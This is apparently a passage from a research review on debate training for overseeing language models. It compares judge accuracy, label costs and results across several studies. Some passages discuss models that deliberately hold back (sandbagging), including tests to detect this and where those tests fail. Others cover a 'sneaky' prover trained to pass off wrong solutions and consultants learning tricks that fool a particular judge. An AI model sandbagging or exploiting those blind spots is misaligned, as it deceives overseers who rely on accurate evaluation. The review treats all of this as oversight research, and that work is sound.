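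Partial credit can also help. On the mathematics problem where training had stalled at 10.2 per cent, Clay and colleagues rewarded the model for reaching any of five intermediate results, and its success rate rose to 92.2 per cent. This too required a known solution. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tested methods that don't need one. Their model had to find a path through a graph with ten branches of ten nodes each, which it never managed at first. Two of the methods judge a step by whether attempts that continue from it succeed, so they had nothing to reward when every attempt failed. Using a stronger model to make the attempts gave useful-looking signals for at least half the steps, but the trained model still failed.

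Adding easier graphs with five branches of five nodes did work, without any change to the training algorithm. But adding graphs with two branches didn't help. After practising on them, the model often explored only two branches of the hard graphs and then stopped. Graphs with very short paths didn't help either, because the model could solve them by looking up a single connection. Prakash and Buvanesh used only one small model, but their result suggests including easier false arguments in Bob's training, chosen so that refuting them requires the same kind of search.

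The evidence for encouraging variety is mixed. *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) rewarded sets of responses for being both accurate and varied, and its models solved more reasoning problems when given several attempts. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) reports that seeking out novel responses reduces the number of samples needed to find a correct one. But *POPE* (2026) found that rewarding varied word choices made few hard problems solvable and destabilised training. In *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026), one version of reinforcement learning reduced the share of problems that a small model could solve within 256 attempts from 51.2 to 47.5 per cent. Varying the instructions brought it back to 50.8 per cent. With a larger base model, the same instructions lowered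 the share from 63.3 to 55.8 per cent.

These experiments all used tasks with checkable answers and models that weren't trying to hold back, and none used a debate with a fallible judge.

Buhl and colleagues list six early ideas for dealing with models that might hold back, but report no tests of them. One is to train another model to predict how much further exploration would gain. Two others are to look inside the network for signs of missed rewards, and a fourth is to study models that researchers have deliberately made to hold back.

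A fifth idea is to draw n responses from a trusted model and measure the reward of the best one. If the best of 1,000 wins far more often than the trained model does, the trained model is probably missing something. The results on best-of-N sampling support using this test for arguments that the trusted model produces at least once in about 1,000 attempts. The test would usually miss an argument that the trusted model produces with probability p = 10⁻⁶.

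The sixth idea is a test that freezes one debater, Alice, and trains the other, Bob, against her. If her reward doesn't fall much, Buhl and colleagues count this as evidence that she wasn't holding back. But an Alice who lost every debate would also pass, because her reward couldn't fall. To find out what Alice is missing, a developer would have to freeze Bob and train a different model in her place.

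## Judgments used when language models are trained to debate

One documented run of debate training used 1,611 human verdicts, all collected for earlier experiments, and roughly 20,000 verdicts from a model. Most experiments also limit the cost of human judging by using a model as the judge, and they don't measure how many judgments the training needed.

### A judge trained once

The judge in Irving and colleagues' 2018 experiment was an image classifier trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few randomly chosen bright pixels. The six-pixel version took 3.84 million training examples, but these were random views of the same labelled images, so people had to label each image only once. The judge then stayed fixed. Training it together with the debaters would have required the true digit during the game, and debate is supposed to work without it.

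Both debaters see the whole image. One claims the true digit, the other claims a false one, and they take turns revealing a pixel to the judge. With six random pixels, the judge recognised 59.4 per cent of the digits. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest one beat all nine possible false claims on 88.9 per cent of the images. With four pixels, the two figures were 48.2 and 85.2 per cent.

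Before each move, the debaters tried 10,000 continuations and had the judge score each one. A six-move game therefore takes 60,000 scores. With nine false claims and three repetitions of each game, one image takes about 1.6 million scores.

This search also exposed the judge's weak points. Its mistakes on random pixels were scattered over many digits, but most successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A debater could reveal only bright pixels, so an honest one couldn't point to the dark gap that distinguishes a 5 from an 8. The only baseline was random pixels, so the experiment doesn't show how much the rivalry between debaters contributed. A single helper choosing informative pixels might also have done well.

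### A full training run

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters to debate hard questions from QuALITY. As in the 2023 experiment with noise by Chen and colleagues, only the debaters can read the story, and one defends the correct answer while the other defends a tempting wrong one. Each writes two speeches.

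The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned on human verdicts about 851 debates and 760 consultancies. In a consultancy, a single model argues to the judge for an assigned answer, which is correct half the time. About 10 per cent of the human verdicts were wrong. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4-Turbo gave overconfident probabilities and agreed with the consultant 72 per cent of the time.

The debaters first learned to imitate 2,574 speeches by people and by GPT-4, then went through two iterations of self-play. In each debate, one side wrote two versions of its first speech and, for each of these, two versions of its second speech, which gave the judge four transcripts. A speech's score was the judge's average confidence in that side over the transcripts that contained the speech.

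Suppose the judge gives Alice 70 and 50 per cent in the two transcripts that follow her first opening, and 60 and 40 per cent in the two that follow her second. The openings then score 0.6 and 0.5. Ordinary preference training would record only that the first is better. Arnesen and colleagues instead train the model towards preferring it with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−7 × (0.6 − 0.5))) = 67 per cent.

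For the two speeches that scored 0.7 and 0.5, the target is 80 per cent. In a preliminary test, two variants of this method won 71 and 67 per cent of debates against a model trained on preferences alone. The version used in the main run narrowly beat both. Including the judge's confidence therefore makes each verdict more useful.

The paper reports 7,512 pairs of speeches per iteration but not the total number of verdicts. The judge gave 10,016 verdicts per iteration (1,252 questions × 2 debates per question × 4 transcripts per debate), or 20,032 over the run, excluding preliminary tests. The total is close to the 20,000 debates in the invented example, where people judge 2,000 and a model judges the rest, but this is a coincidence.

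The fully trained model won 67 per cent of its debates against other versions, compared with 31 per cent for the model that had only learned by imitation. On 433 test questions, the judge was also four percentage points more accurate with the trained debaters, although the reward never used the correct answers. The judge was a model, and Arnesen and colleagues didn't test whether people also judged the trained models' debates more accurately.

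### What the opponent adds

Unlike a single consultancy, a debate gives the judge arguments for both answers, so Arnesen and colleagues added two fairer baselines. In an ensembled consultancy, the judge separately assesses one consultant for each answer, and the researchers average the results. In a double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants together, but neither has seen the other's speeches.

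| Protocol | Judge accuracy, averaged over training |
|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% |
| Double consultancy | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Judges were nine points more accurate with debate than with single consultancy, and seven of those points come from hearing both sides. Refutation seems to add little, because the judge was just as accurate after debates with only one speech per side, in which nobody can reply. Most of debate's remaining advantage over double consultancy is on hard questions, where accuracy was 65.7 per cent with debate and 62.0 with double consultancy, compared with 82.5 and 82.2 on easy questions.

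An opponent may matter more during training. The consultants also became more convincing, raising their success rate from 36 per cent to about 50, but the judge became no more accurate. By the end of training, the consultants quoted 70 per cent fewer words from the story than at the start, while the debaters quoted 96 per cent more. Arnesen and colleagues also compared the models' win rates under their judge with those under GPT-4o, which they hadn't fine-tuned, and found a correlation of 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants. The consultants had apparently learned tricks that worked on one particular judge, and an opponent makes such tricks less likely to succeed.

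### What a human verdict costs

Some of the human verdicts came from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Without changing any model's weights, the study had each debater write several versions of each argument, 16 in the main tests, and had a second model pick the most persuasive. With 16 versions, two debaters and three rounds, the second model has to score 96 arguments per debate. The main text doesn't give the total number of scores.

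Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 human judgments but used only 953 in the final test. They used the others to train and select the judges and to refine the procedure. They started with 30 judges and kept 21.

| Judge | Question only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The work took over a thousand hours, or more than nine minutes per judgment. At that rate, people would have needed about 3,100 hours to do the judging that a model did in the run by Arnesen and colleagues. At the two minutes per judgment assumed in earlier examples, they would have needed only 670 hours.

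Fresh judges would also be hard to find. Someone who has judged one debate about a story knows too much to judge another debate about it impartially, so Khan and colleagues showed each person a story only once. Self-play needed eight verdicts per question in each iteration, which would have required eight different people.

Discarding uncertain verdicts makes the remaining ones more reliable but more expensive. When Khan and colleagues kept only judgments with at least 75 per cent confidence, 65 per cent of the questions remained, and accuracy on those was 94 per cent. At that rate, a developer who wanted 1,000 judgments with that level of confidence would have to pay for about 1,540.

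*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) provided the other human verdicts, from 413 judged sessions. Most of the debaters were students from a university debate team. Judges could ask questions and decided when to end each session.

| Session | Number | Accuracy | Average rounds | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
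| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

With human debaters, debate was more accurate (p = 0.04) and took fewer rounds, but with GPT-4 there was no significant difference. Khan and colleagues did find an advantage for debate with GPT-4-Turbo, which suggests that selecting the strongest arguments matters.

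Michael and colleagues measure length in rounds and text instead of hours. They report that debates are 68 per cent as long as consultancies, which matches the ratio of their rounds. But debaters write more per round than consultants (1,319 characters compared with 1,004), so a debate still contains almost 90 per cent as much argument to read.

They also put a price on the judge's time. The judge's score is

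log₂(probability given to the correct answer) − 0.05 × (number of extra rounds).

A judge who gives the correct answer 90 per cent after two extra rounds scores −0.25, and one who gives it 50 per cent with no extra rounds scores −1. Only human debate averaged above −1. The penalty for extra rounds isn't the main reason the other kinds of session didn't, since their averages would be about −1 even without it. Judges were right in at least three quarters of those sessions, but they lost many points on confident wrong verdicts, which would also be misleading as training labels.

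The penalty may have reduced accuracy somewhat. In a third of the wrong verdicts on human debates, the judge ended the debate after one round or right after changing sides, so the debaters had no chance to correct the mistake.

### Known answers in place of verdicts

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained models without human verdicts, but they needed to know the answer to every training problem. They wanted legible solutions, meaning ones that people can check. Their prover, a model from the GPT-4 family, solves grade-school mathematics problems in one of two roles. It earns a reward for convincing the verifier, a much smaller model, with a correct solution in the helpful role or a wrong one in the sneaky role.

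Each round starts with fresh copies of both models. The verifier first learns to distinguish correct from incorrect solutions, including those the provers wrote in earlier rounds. The prover then trains against it. Kirchner and colleagues added 100,000 problems written by ChatGPT to an existing collection and gave each model half of the total.

A program labels each solution by comparing its final answer with the known one, so people don't label anything between rounds. Every round has the same number of solutions per problem, but the main text doesn't give that number. Some of ChatGPT's answers may be wrong, although a preliminary check found no significant effect on the verifier's accuracy.

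People judged solutions only in the tests, with 45 seconds for each. Over the rounds, they became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, and less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's. The result for the sneaky prover comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed. The training transferred from a small verifier to people, which Kirchner and colleagues found surprising.

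This worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When it had a ten-thousandth, training was unstable. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover solved problems well, but its solutions were hard to check. Kirchner and colleagues suspect a sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of a similar model too easily, though they didn't rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause.

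One known answer can be reused for any number of solutions, as with Hammond and Adam-Day's labelled programs. But Kirchner and colleagues expect their method to be less useful where true answers are too hard or expensive to collect.

### Labels saved and verdicts moved

Using a model judge reduces human work but leaves the number of verdicts the same. The table separates the two.

| Study | Human verdicts on arguments | Model verdicts | What improved |
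|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues | none | about 1.6 million scores per image | 59.4% to 88.9%, against random pixels |
| Michael and colleagues | 413, all for measurement | none | 74% to 84%, against consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues | 6,476, of which 953 in the final test | 96 scored arguments per debate in the main tests | 78% to 88% for human judges, against consultancy |
| Arnesen and colleagues | 1,611, reused | about 20,000 | 4 points over training |
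| Kirchner and colleagues | only in tests | total not given | people check correct solutions more accurately |

Branching debates require fewer verdicts. Four transcripts give three pairs of speeches to compare, whereas scoring each speech in its own debate would take six transcripts. Training on the judge's confidence also gets more information from each verdict. Both savings would apply equally if people did the judging.

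GPT-4-Turbo gave the other 20,000 verdicts. Fine-tuning it took only 1,611 examples because it could already judge debates fairly well. It had learned this from human text and feedback, which the 1,611 does not include. The 2026 runs by Kenton and colleagues also used a model as the judge, and collected eight votes per exchange, which increased the number of verdicts.

A fixed judge also has to assess debaters that differ from those in its training data. Arnesen and colleagues trained their judge on transcripts by people and GPT-4, then used it to judge an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Its training data included no human verdicts on Llama's arguments. The judge was unusually sceptical of the untrained consultant, and Arnesen and colleagues suspect this was because the consultant was less skilled or had an unfamiliar style. Michael and colleagues had recommended having people judge new debates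 throughout training as the debaters improve. They didn't say how many judgments this would take, and Arnesen and colleagues didn't try it.

### Accuracy against the number of judgments

None of these studies plots accuracy against the number of human judgments used in training. Arnesen and colleagues plot accuracy against the debaters' win rate. All the versions on that plot come from the final training run on the full set of verdicts, so the plot doesn't show what half as many verdicts would have achieved. Arnesen and colleagues also don't report how a judge fine-tuned on 400 human verdicts would compare with one fine-tuned on 1,611.

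Khan and colleagues come closest to measuring the effect of more judgments. For consultancy, they plot the judge's accuracy against the number of versions of each argument that a second model chooses from. More versions require more verdicts from the second model, and the judge's accuracy falls because the selection helps consultants with the wrong answer more than those with the right one. In debate, more persuasive models made the judge more accurate. Additional verdicts can therefore raise or lower accuracy, depending on the protocol.

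Measuring such a curve with people would take many verdicts. If accuracy is around 76 per cent, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change of four percentage points requires about 1,800 verdicts before training and 1,800 after it, by a standard calculation. A curve with five points would take 9,000 verdicts, more than five times the number of human verdicts used to train the judge. At just over nine minutes each, these would take about 1,400 hours.

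### Debate at equal label cost

When judges give one verdict per question and read the same amount, they have usually been more accurate with debate than with a single consultant. Khan and colleagues limited both protocols to 900 words and found that human judges were ten percentage points more accurate with debate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared 448 debate sessions with 448 consultancy sessions on claims about COVID-19. Judges with mainstream views and sceptics were both more accurate with debate, though it helped the mainstream group more.

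These comparisons favour debate, because a single consultant presents only one side. When Arnesen and colleagues gave the judge both sides in double consultancy, debate was only two points better. Neither Khan and colleagues nor Michael and colleagues used this baseline, so part of their ten-point differences may come from the judge hearing both sides. Human debaters might gain more from replying to each other, since judges in the 2023 study rated them much better than GPT-4 at engaging with the opponent's arguments.

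All these figures measure how well a judge chooses between two given answers. A developer needs to know which training method produces a model that gives better answers. They could find out by training two copies of a model with the same number of human labels, one by debate and the other by direct feedback, and comparing their answers on new questions. None of the experiments in the table does this.

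Kirchner and colleagues compare two kinds of training that use the same known answers as labels. A prover trained only to be correct solved more problems than the helpful prover, but people found its solutions increasingly hard to check. A developer therefore can't rank the methods by labels alone, and must also decide how much checkability is worth.

Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, predicts that debate gains nothing when both models know the same things. The alternative in this analysis is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model criticises its own answers according to written principles. Let K be the best score that the better model can reach alone, and η the value of what only the other model knows. The gain from debate is then

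√(K² + η²) − K.

With K = 0.8, the gain is 0 for η = 0, about 0.006 for η = 0.1, and 0.2 for η = 0.6. Self-play between two copies of one model corresponds to η = 0.

The formula follows from strong assumptions. Young represents each model's knowledge as a set of directions in space and the scoring rule as one preferred direction. Young also assumes that each method finds the best answer available to it and that the score is always right. The judge can't be fooled and judging takes no effort, which leaves out the main reasons for using debate. Arnesen and colleagues found a four-point gain with two copies of one model, but this was a gain in how often a fallible judge was right, so it doesn't contradict the theorem.

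The prediction also holds only when the two models have exactly the same knowledge. Suppose each model's knowledge is a single line and the two lines are 10 degrees apart. If the preferred direction is at right angles to the line halfway between them, each model alone scores only 0.09, but together they can score 1. Young gets a small gain for similar models by assuming that the preferred direction relates to both models' knowledge in the same way.

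Young also shows that when the best answer requires knowledge from both models, a strong enough incentive to win can stop them from combining it. The threshold for this incentive is the difference between the best combined score and the best score they can reach without cooperating. A developer who pairs different models for their combined knowledge might therefore have to weaken the competition that seemed to keep debaters from exploiting the judge in the experiment by Arnesen and colleagues.
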